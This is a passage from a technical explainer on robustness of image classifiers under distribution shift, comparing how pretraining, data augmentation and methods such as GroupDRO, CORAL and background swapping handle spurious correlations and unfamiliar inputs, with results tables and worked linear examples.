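The result for the spurious tint held for most strengths of the correlation. But when 90% of training images had the tint of their class, the pretrained models showed some effective robustness. At that strength, random tints are so rare in training that the shift is nearly out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see the same effect in Tu and colleagues' experiments, where pretrained language models learned from rare counterexamples.

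The boundary may be gradual because, in the linear model, gradient descent is slow to change the weights along a direction in which the training inputs barely vary. In least squares, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about a hundred times as many steps to fit. The initial weights along such a direction can therefore still matter at the end of an ordinary training run, even though longer training would eventually remove their effect.

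### Natural shifts

The benefit of pretraining also varies across natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on it. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, some of the same models had large gains.

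Most natural test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so the researchers also divided three of them. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in the new test set and used its output to estimate the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

for each test image $x$. They counted an image as out-of-support if the ratio was below 0.2.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
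|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very low on both |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | low in-support, high out-of-support |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 | low in-support, high out-of-support |

Out-of-support images are usually harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Reweighting these images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones shrank the gap, but it remained large. The in-support results for Sketch and ImageNet-R are less certain because they come from so few images.

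ImageNet-V2 complicates the rule because pretraining hardly helped on its out-of-support images, which made up 81% of the dataset according to the classifier. These images look much like the in-support ones, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because more of its images are difficult, not because they are unfamiliar. If so, pretraining helps with an out-of-support shift only when poor extrapolation causes the errors.

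Newer pretrained models continue to improve on unfamiliar images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes on its frozen features beat those on DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and from unusual viewpoints. These gains are in raw accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from better features for ordinary photographs.

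### CLIP and EVA on two kinds of shift

DomainBed's datasets allow a comparison across tasks. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on CLIP and on EVA, a vision transformer with a billion parameters. They used PACS and Office-Home, where image style changes, and Colored MNIST and CelebA-HB, where a spurious correlation changes. The task in CelebA-HB is to predict whether a face has a beard, and the spurious feature is whether the person wears a hat.

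| Average accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | CelebA-HB | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no shift | 86.6 | 83.6 | 96.3 | 80.4 |
| ERM | 51.5 | 52.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| CLIP probe, ResNet-50 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| CLIP probe, large transformer | 52.5 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| EVA probe | 51.3 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 90.7 |
| ERM on balanced pairs | 71.2 | 66.1 | 84.8 | 65.7 |

On PACS and Office-Home, the two large transformers did better on unseen domains than a ResNet-50 did with no shift. Their pretraining data may already have included similar drawings and clip art. On the other two datasets, they did about as well as ordinary ERM. Scale or architecture also matters, since the CLIP probe with a ResNet-50 was 21 points worse than ERM on PACS.

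The bottom row shows Li and colleagues' proposed method, which pairs each training image with one that has similar domain-related features, such as colour, but a different label. It then runs ERM on these pairs and balances the validation data in the same way. The method raised accuracy by about 20 points on Colored MNIST and 14 on CelebA-HB, but slightly lowered it on the other two datasets. Removing the bias and pretraining on more data helped on different datasets.

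A linear probe can perform poorly even when the pretrained features contain what it needs, because its final layer learns from the biased data and can pick up the spurious correlation. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* therefore evaluates pretrained features with a final layer trained on data from the shifted distribution. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) improves linear probes on frozen features by first whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitening adds no information about the task, so at least some of the failure must come from how the final layer uses the features.

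### Do better pretrained models overcome bias?

Several results seem to contradict the claim that pretraining doesn't help with biased data. Pham and colleagues found that pretrained models had significantly lower worst-group error than models trained from scratch. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) compares pretraining on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet with pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 6 points for a vision transformer but only 1.5 points for a convolutional network. In language, the whitening study found much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with the older BERT.

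Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy across many pretrained models, on every image dataset tested except one of chest X-rays. A better model can therefore make fewer mistakes in every group while still relying on the spurious feature as much as its average accuracy would predict. Its accuracy would then improve, but its effective robustness would not.

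A developer may care mainly about the gain in worst-group accuracy itself. In the same study, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 88.9% with a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. This is close to GroupDRO's 91.4% with a ResNet-50. However, worst-group accuracy was only weakly related to average accuracy among the less accurate models on Waterbirds, and many of them scored around 20% on the worst group whatever their average.

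An experiment in *$A^2$* (2026) involves an out-of-support shift, although its results look like a stronger counterexample. Every cat in the training set is indoors and every dog outdoors, and the test set reverses this. The linear example with two identical features predicts that pretraining can help with this kind of shift. Worst-group accuracy with DINOv2 features rose from 56.0% for the smallest network to 68.2% and 79.2% for larger ones, then dipped to 76.8% for the largest. Retraining the final layer with group labels did not help the smallest network (54.5%), probably because the training data contained no outdoor cats or indoor dogs to give more weight to.

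Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, made a much larger comparison, with 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models. They built training sets with three kinds of problem, alone and in combination:

- a spurious correlation with 1% of counterexamples
- too few examples of some attribute, such as a colour
- an attribute value that appears only in the test set

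Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of every algorithm, from 62.4% to 81.5% for a plain ResNet-18. Spurious correlation was still the hardest problem, and adding another problem to it hardly lowered accuracy further.

In the same study, most pretrained and fine-tuned models beat zero-shot models such as CLIP and GPT-4o when there was no spurious correlation, but most fell behind when there was one. The zero-shot models had never trained on the biased data, so this suggests that fine-tuning introduces the bias and that pretraining doesn't prevent it. Skipping fine-tuning is not a general solution, though, because the zero-shot models averaged only 32% on three real-world datasets of wildlife, satellite and tumour images.

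### When the features change during training

Under the linear theorem, the initial weights cannot affect predictions on familiar inputs and survive unchanged for unfamiliar ones, but neither result holds exactly for a deep network.

The claim about familiar inputs does have a more general basis. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, any sufficiently flexible network would reach the best possible prediction for every input in the training distribution, whatever its starting weights. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can usually fit all their labels in many ways. The logistic loss then has no minimum, so the theorem's second condition fails. The starting weights can affect which solution the network reaches, and therefore its predictions for new images of familiar kinds. Pretraining could therefore raise accuracy on waterbirds on land, even though the training set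 contains some.

Training length matters for the same reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from a CLIP model that could already classify ImageNet images zero-shot and varied the fine-tuning settings. The model kept substantial effective robustness, even to the spurious tint, when fine-tuned with a low learning rate or few passes through the data. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy both with and without the shift, so a developer tuning for accuracy would not choose them.

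For unfamiliar inputs, the initial weights may have no effect at all. Anguita and colleagues analysed a network in which each feature's effect on the output is a product of weights from two layers. They reset the output to zero before fine-tuning, so pretraining can act only through the first layer. When several solutions fit the fine-tuning data, the scale of the initial weights determines which one the network reaches. In one limiting case, it reaches the solution with the smallest value of

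$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|p_i|}$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s effect after pretraining and $\beta_i$ its effect after fine-tuning. Suppose that a core and a spurious feature are always equal in the fine-tuning data, which require only that their effects add up to 1. If their pretrained effects were 4 and 1, fine-tuning gives them effects of 0.8 and 0.2, so the network still relies mostly on the core feature.

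With very large initial weights, the same network instead minimises the plain sum of squares and gives each feature an effect of 0.5, whatever it learned in pretraining. Pretraining also has no influence in another limiting case, where the network favours solutions that use few features. In experiments with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, larger initial weights led to worse results after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. If the fine-tuning data determine every effect, all these cases lead to the same solution, so the claim about familiar inputs holds for this network.

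Fine-tuning can also worsen a network's predictions on inputs far from the fine-tuning data, which is impossible in the linear model. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers that could already classify ImageNet images. They used each of eight ImageNet variants in turn for fine-tuning and tested on the other seven. A transformer first pretrained on two billion captioned images (LAION-2B) lost 38.1 points on average. One trained only on ImageNet, with strong augmentation, gained 1.3 points and ended up more accurate on the other variants than the LAION-2B transformer.

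The LAION-2B model also lost accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs, falling from 68.8% to 36.3% on ImageNet-R and from 75.6% to 59.4% on ImageNet-V2. Changes to the features appear to be responsible, since linear probing, which leaves them fixed, reduced accuracy by only 2.0 points on average. The loss also depended heavily on the settings, shrinking from 38.1 to 4.8 points with a different optimiser and a low learning rate. Pretraining on a huge dataset can thus make a model good at extrapolating, but the developer has to preserve that ability during fine-tuning.

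### Combining pretraining with bias correction

If pretraining mainly improves extrapolation, a method that corrects bias should add a separate benefit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the WILDS satellite-image task, where models are trained on images from 2002 to 2012 and tested on images from 2016 and 2017. Models also do worse in regions with few training images. The researchers used a pretrained CLIP network to help with the later years. For the underrepresented regions, they used Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the final layer on group-balanced data.

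Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. They also corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. Some of DFR's benefit may come from the out-of-distribution validation set that the researchers used to retrain the final layer.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 images with a spurious tint in training and an unfamiliar black border in testing. Training on randomly tinted images removed the bias, and combining this with pretraining gave the highest accuracy under the shift, but not the highest effective robustness. The two techniques corrected more of the same images here, perhaps because every test image had both problems.

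Another approach is to replace the biased training set with a small, carefully built one. Large unbiased datasets are expensive, but a pretrained model may need only a few examples, which may not have to be diverse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA's hair-colour task, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men.

One experiment started with 32 photographs of women. An image-editing model made a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, leaving everything outside the hair region unchanged. In the resulting 64 images, age, hairstyle and other attributes do not predict whether the hair is blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness.

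Pretraining was essential to this result. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pairs were also robust for their level of accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples. The pretrained model also generalised better to men, although the 64 images showed only women. It had a further advantage because the researchers initialised its final layer from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it may already have encoded some information about the task. Training on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, but not as well as training on the edited pairs.

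## How does data augmentation change what a model learns?

Data augmentation makes a model rely less on whatever the augmentation varies. This can greatly improve accuracy under shift if the augmentation varies a spurious feature or an incidental detail of individual images, but it can reduce accuracy if the augmentation varies the core feature. Augmentation also reduces the number of labelled examples needed, because each example stands in for many similar ones, and this is mostly what flips and crops provide. The large gains under shift come from augmentations designed with the shift in mind, and it is debatable whether ERM with such an augmentation is still a simple baseline.

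### Averaging the loss over transformations

During training, the software usually picks a new random transformation for an image each time the network sees it. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe this as ERM with an averaged loss. If the transformations $g$ come from a distribution $Q$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(g x_i), y_i)\big]$$

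Each step uses only one random transformation per image, but its gradient is correct on average. Augmentation changes only the data, not the training algorithm.

Their main theory assumes that transformed examples have the same distribution as the originals. For mirroring, this means that gulls facing left are as common as gulls facing right. For any quantity $f$ computed from an example $X$, such as the gradient of the loss, it then follows that

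$$\mathrm{Cov}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Cov}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{Cov}_g\,f(gX)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over all transformations. The last term is the variation among transformed copies of the same example. Averaging removes this variation without changing the mean, so the model's weights are less affected by which examples happened to be in the training set. The gain is largest when the gradient differs a lot between copies.

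Linear regression illustrates how augmentation can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that a pretrained network computes 20 features, and that mirroring an image reverses the sign of 10 of them and leaves the others unchanged. If an image and its mirror image have the same label, the 10 features that change sign have true weights of zero. Without mirrored copies, ordinary least squares still has to estimate all 20 weights, which took about 200 labels in the earlier example. When mirrored copies are added to the training data, whatever a sign-changing feature adds to the prediction for an image, it subtracts for the copy, so least squares sets its weight to zero. That leaves only 10 weights to estimate, and about 100 labels give the same error.

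Chen and colleagues found that flips and crops improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, especially when it had only half of the training images. Augmentation reduces variance by averaging over transformed examples. If those examples have a somewhat different distribution from the originals, averaging also adds bias, so augmentation may do more harm than good.

The variance argument concerns new examples from the training distribution. Under shift, it predicts only the improvement that usually comes with better ordinary accuracy.

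### Making a spurious feature less reliable

Augmentation can also change which features a model uses, even with unlimited data. Consider a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature is the label plus random noise with variance 1. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Least squares then solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{core}} \\ w_{\text{spurious}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

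The matrix contains the average squares and products of the two features, and the right-hand side contains each feature's average product with the label. The solution is a core weight of 0.265 and a spurious weight of 0.588. In a minority example, the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so the average score for the correct label is 0.265 − 0.588 = −0.32. Because this score is negative, the model misclassifies most minority examples.

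Now suppose an augmentation adds fresh noise with mean 0 and variance 9 to the spurious feature each time the model sees an example. The feature's average square rises from 1 to 10, and nothing else in the equations changes. The weights become 0.483 and 0.041, and the average minority score becomes +0.44, which has the right sign.

The noise has exactly the same effect as a penalty on the spurious weight. If $c$ is the core feature, $s$ the spurious one and $\eta$ the added noise, then

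$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_{\text{core}}c + w_{\text{spurious}}(s+\eta) - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_{\text{core}}c + w_{\text{spurious}}s - y)^2\big] + 9\,w_{\text{spurious}}^2$$

because the noise averages zero and is independent of everything else. In this example, any noise variance above 0.44 is enough to correct the sign.

It matters which feature receives the noise. The next table compares the options, with accuracy measured on clean examples.

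| Where training adds noise of variance 9 | Core weight | Spurious weight | Average minority score | Minority accuracy | Accuracy on the original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.265 | 0.588 | −0.32 | 11% | 91% |
| Spurious feature | 0.483 | 0.041 | +0.44 | 82% | 86% |
| Core feature | 0.035 | 0.772 | −0.74 | 0% | 90% |
| Both features | 0.086 | 0.073 | +0.01 | 56% | 93% |

Adding noise to the spurious feature gives by far the best minority accuracy but the worst accuracy on the original distribution. A developer who chose an augmentation by ordinary validation accuracy would therefore reject it, for the same reason that validation on the training domains favours models that rely on colour in Colored MNIST.

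Augmentation can work even when the training set contains no counterexamples. If the spurious feature always matches the label, least squares gives it a weight of 1 and the core feature a weight of 0. GroupDRO cannot correct this because there are no minority examples to upweight. Adding the same noise to the spurious feature changes the core weight to 0.474 and the spurious weight to 0.053, so the model classifies most test counterexamples correctly.

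Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, generalise the penalty to any augmentation that leaves each example unchanged on average. For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the augmented squared loss is

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + n\,\theta^\top \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal G}(X)\,\theta$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal G}(X)$ measures how much the augmentation varies each feature, averaged over the training set. Equal noise on every feature gives ridge regression, which penalises all weights equally. Random masking erases each feature with probability $\beta$ and scales up the features that remain, and its penalty on each weight is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times that feature's average square. Erasing only the spurious feature 90% of the time would therefore give a penalty of 9, the same as the noise in the example.

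Lin and colleagues find that such penalties always reduce overfitting to label noise, but that penalising some weights more than others can help or harm. The harm is most common in regression with more features than examples. Classification is harmed less because only the sign of the score matters. In the bottom row of the table, for instance, the weights are so small that the squared error increases from 0.26 to 0.74, yet classification accuracy on the original distribution rises.

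### Making individual examples harder to memorise

Augmentation can also change the details that a model would use to memorise an example. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) illustrates this with a network that detects cows. Most cows in the training set stand on grass, so the network may learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows in deserts. Similarly, if most cows face right, it may learn what a right-facing cow looks like and memorise the rest. Mirroring the images makes both directions equally common, so the network can learn both.

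Shen and colleagues proved that augmentation can help a two-layer convolutional network learn rare features. In their setup, each input has one patch with a true feature, whose sign gives the label, and another patch with strong random noise. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and fits the remaining examples by memorising their noise. With an augmentation that turns every true feature into each of the others, it learns all of them. The proof assumes very high-dimensional inputs and a fixed training time. In an experiment, they moved only a spurious feature, by up to two pixels in each pass through the data, and left all other pixels unchanged. This significantly improved test performance.

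An augmentation may not need to change every detail. In the earlier linear example of memorisation, ERM failed on new minority examples because the squared length of the noise was 100, above the threshold of about 47. Randomising slightly more than half of the noise at each step would therefore be enough for ERM to classify these examples correctly.

The benefit of augmentation depends on the amount of training data. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression problem with many domains and an augmentation that redraws only the example-specific noise. With 5,000 training examples, the augmentation lowered the error on new domains. With 100,000, it made no difference, because the model was already unlikely to memorise individual examples.

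### Targeted augmentation

Gao and colleagues also give a rule for designing augmentations for new domains. They sort the features of an input by whether they predict the label across all domains and whether they vary between domains. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the four kinds might be:

| | Varies between cameras | Does not vary between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the species** | habitat, such as savanna or forest | the animal's appearance |
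| **Does not predict the species** | whether there are two trees or three | which way the animal faces |

A generic augmentation, such as mirroring, changes only features that neither vary between cameras nor help identify the animal. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat, because an elephant is much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest.

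Their theory explains why generic augmentation is not enough. With few cameras, a model can recognise each one by its trees and recall which animals appear there. This knowledge is useless at a new camera, and more photographs from the same cameras do not prevent the model from relying on it. Suppose a linear model has unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains, and let $B$ be the extra error from ignoring every feature that varies between domains. The next table gives the excess error on new domains, along with the values for 200 training domains, 5 useful domain features and 500 spurious ones. The table assumes that these features vary ten times as much between domains as within them.

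| Augmentation | Excess error on new domains | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | at least $B(1 - D/p)$, where $p$ is the number of domain features | at least 60% of $B$ |
| Domain-invariant | $B$ | 100% of $B$ |
| Targeted | at most on the order of $\log D / D$ | at most 6% of $B$ |

Targeted augmentation thus reduces the number of domains needed, much as ordinary augmentation reduces the number of examples.

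Gao and colleagues tested one targeted augmentation on each of three real datasets. For the wildlife cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For the tumour slides, they used an existing augmentation that varies the colours of the two stains laboratories use. For the birdsong recordings, they pasted each call onto a recording from the same region and varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings.

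The table shows results on data from new cameras, hospitals and microphones. The tumour scores are accuracies, and the others are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every species equally. The "best other method" is the highest-scoring of the generic augmentations and methods such as CORAL, IRM and domain-adversarial training.

| Dataset | Best other method | Pasting onto any background | Targeted augmentation |
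|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Tumour slides | 75.3 | not tested | 90.5 |
| Birdsong | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Ignoring habitat lowered performance by 1.8 points on the wildlife photographs and 4.1 on the birdsong. On the wildlife photographs, targeted augmentation gave effective robustness, while generic augmentations only moved models along the usual line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance.

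Augmentation helped less when the pretrained model was stronger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the tumour slides, it reached 96.0% accuracy at new hospitals without augmentation and 97.1% when they varied the stains. On the wildlife photographs, targeted augmentation raised the model's score from 43.5 to 45.5. Large-scale pretraining may already make a model less sensitive to some of the variations that augmentation introduces.

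### When common augmentations do harm

Stronger augmentation can make reliance on backgrounds worse. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compares ERM using ordinary flips and crops with ERM using a heavier combination of mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and random colour changes. It tests both on Waterbirds, Spawrious (generated images of four dog breeds in six settings) and generated images of vehicles, using pretrained ResNet-50s throughout. The last column shows background swapping, the paper's own augmentation for this problem.

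| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | ERM, heavy augmentation | GroupDRO | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 74.3 | 82.2 | about 93 |
| Waterbirds, no minority examples | 33.4 | 15.9 | 27.6 | 92.2 |
| Spawrious, an easy version | 89.1 | 31.6 | 91.9 | 88.9 |
| Spawrious, a hard version | 51.3 | 19.6 | 47.1 | 64.3 |
| Vehicles | 9.5 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 87.2 |

Heavy augmentation hardly changed worst-group accuracy on the full Waterbirds dataset, but it lowered average accuracy from 93.6% to 87.4%. In every other row it made worst-group accuracy much worse. Accuracy on the validation data was similar with and without heavy augmentation, so underfitting does not explain the Waterbirds results. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the augmentations strengthen the bias towards backgrounds, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the two-feature example, where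 noise on the core feature pushes the model towards the spurious one. Mixup, which blends two photographs, may obscure a bird's beak and feet more than it obscures a stretch of water.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that even ordinary random cropping makes networks rely more on texture and less on shape. Crops often cut off part of an object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide. Augmentations that alter an image's appearance make networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

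Cropping can also lower accuracy on particular classes while raising the average. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and reduced the minimum crop size from 100% of the image to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random cropping lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes compared with a fixed central crop.

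Balestriero and colleagues explain the harm with a theorem. If an augmentation changes an example's true label but training keeps the old one, a network that fits the augmented data perfectly must learn the wrong label for the altered example. The same crop may preserve the label for one class and change it for another. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found class-specific harm from weight decay, which does not alter the images.

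The harm can carry over to a new task, so a developer who downloads a pretrained network can also inherit the side effects of its augmentation. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 species. Using random crops in pretraining lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%.

Some of the reported harm comes from ambiguous labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, and augmentation may only change which of the two labels a network predicts. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the networks with labels that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. Under the new labels, accuracy on barn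 spiders, one of the original examples, was highest with the strongest cropping.

The remaining harm arises mainly when augmentation makes two classes look alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training on it as "car" teaches the network to call wheels cars. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the harmed classes by not augmenting them, which in this example would mean not cropping the wheel images. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for the classes with the largest increase in false positives, such as cars.

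| Accuracy (%) | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cropping for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 |
| Mild cropping for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| No cropping for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 |
| Weaker cropping for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 |

Their method recovered about half of what mild cropping would have gained on the affected classes, at almost no cost to the average.

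### Swapping and generating backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer use background swapping, a targeted augmentation for spurious backgrounds. They train a small network to separate the foreground from the background, and another network fills the hole where each object was. They then train the classifier with ordinary ERM, pasting objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. For Waterbirds, the first network needed rough outlines of the birds in only 287 images.

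Background swapping helped most when the training set had no minority examples. It then reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while GroupDRO, CORAL and last-layer retraining all did worse than plain ERM. Swapping backgrounds creates the missing combinations of object and background, so the training data doesn't need to contain them. It did not improve results on the easy version of Spawrious, where ERM already did well.

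The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Filling the hole with the image's average colour worked only slightly worse than using the generative network. Precise outlines mattered more, and accuracy fell sharply when the outlines were too small to cover the whole bird.

Swapping can only recombine what the dataset already contains. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of making new examples from real images, since the new examples cannot show capture conditions or object appearances absent from the original data. Simulators can, but they are expensive to build and their images look different from photographs.

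Image generators can also add variety. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) isolates the object in each training image and uses a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds for it from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". It then trains the network to represent the same object similarly on different backgrounds, before fine-tuning it with GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Without the first training stage, it was 89.6%.

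Most of that improvement is possible without generated images. In the same comparison, GroupDRO trained on the original data reached 91.6% and last-layer retraining reached 92.3%. The generated images seemed more useful on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading contexts, where the full method reached 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for GroupDRO and 72.8% for last-layer retraining. Like GroupDRO, the full method used group labels in training.

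A generator can also reproduce the bias it is supposed to remove. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that conditional generators learn the joint distribution of the condition and the image, including any spurious correlation. If nearly all the waterbirds in a generator's training data are on water, most of the waterbirds it generates will be on water too. Yadav and colleagues avoid this by specifying the background in the prompt, but this requires knowing that the background is the problem.

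Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to do without this knowledge in *SAGE*. They cluster the training images of each class by their features in a pretrained network, assuming that images with the same spurious feature tend to fall into the same cluster. They then fine-tune a text-to-image model to generate images for each cluster, with more for the rare ones. They train the classifier by ERM on equal numbers of real and generated images, then retrain its final layer on a second, balanced set of generated images.

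Without group labels, Luo and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to about 90%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect harmless differences, such as pose or lighting. In that case, the method would generate more unusual poses without correcting the bias.

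### Is ERM with augmentation still a simple baseline?

ERM with any of these augmentations still minimises an average loss, so judged by its objective it is standard training. But the objective is a poor guide to how much a method assumes. In the two-feature example, adding noise to the spurious feature is the same operation as penalising its weight, although most researchers would describe the noise as data augmentation and the penalty as a specialised method.

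It is more informative to compare what the developer has to know or supply.

| Training method | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| ERM with flips and crops | general knowledge of which changes preserve the label |
| GroupDRO | a group label for every training example |
| CORAL | a domain label for every training example |
| ERM with varied stain colours | knowledge that stain colour differs between hospitals and does not indicate a tumour |
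| ERM with animals pasted onto new backgrounds | outlines of the animals, and a record of which species each camera has seen |
| ERM with background swapping | knowledge that the background is misleading, and a few hundred rough outlines |
| Luo and colleagues' method | a pretrained image encoder and an image generator |

As a rough test, an augmentation counts as part of standard training if the developer would have chosen it without expecting a shift. Flips and crops meet this test, but pasting an elephant onto another camera's background does not. When such pasting helps, it is therefore better evidence for using knowledge about the shift than for standard training. DomainBed's random colour changes are a borderline case, because they are common in ordinary image training but also resemble some of the differences between the benchmark's domains.

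By this test, the 90.5% on tumour slides does not show that ERM beats CORAL, because only the ERM model was trained with augmentation that varied the stain colour, which is irrelevant to the label. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the varied stains, much as DomainBed uses the same crops and colour changes for every algorithm. A specialised method might then have little left to correct, because the augmentation would already have reduced the model's reliance on stain colour.

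Generated images also make augmentation harder to separate from pretraining. A diffusion model can add a forest behind a duck because it has learned from a huge collection of other images. When the generated images improve a classifier, some of the improvement comes from the diffusion model's pretraining, even if the classifier starts from random weights.

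## How much comes from pretraining, augmentation and the algorithm?

The choice of pretrained model usually makes the largest difference. Augmentation makes a large difference on some datasets and almost none on others, and the algorithm matters mainly when the training data contain a spurious correlation. We can't assign each a fixed share of the improvement, because their effects depend on each other. For example, pretraining can make augmentation nearly redundant on some datasets and more useful on others.

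### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They treat each image $x$ as having a label $y$ and another attribute $a$ that should not affect the prediction. For pictures of coloured shapes, the label might be the shape and the attribute the colour. The distribution of the data is then

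$$p(y, a, x) = p(y\mid a)\;p(a)\;p(x\mid y,a)$$

They assume that a shift can change which combinations of shape and colour are common, but not what a red heart looks like. This gives three basic shifts:

- *Spurious correlation* changes $p(y\mid a)$. For example, nearly every heart in the training set is red and nearly every square is blue.
- *Low-data drift* changes $p(a)$. The training set has only a handful of blue shapes of any kind.
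- *Unseen data* is the extreme case, with no blue shapes in training at all.

In the test set, every combination is equally common.

Wiles and colleagues tested pretraining on ImageNet, five domain generalisation algorithms (including IRM, CORAL and domain-adversarial training) and four heuristic augmentations, which apply hand-designed changes such as crops and colour shifts. They also tested learned augmentation. They trained a generative network to change an attribute of an image but keep its label, for example by changing a red heart to blue, and then trained the classifier on the altered images.

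| Shift | Pretraining | Heuristic augmentation | Learned augmentation | Domain generalisation algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | consistent gain | consistent gain from crops and colour changes, mixed results from the rest | best | little gain |
| Low-data drift | best | some gain from crops and colour changes | some gain | some gain from most |
| Unseen data | joint best | crops and colour changes joint best | consistently good | domain-adversarial training consistently good |

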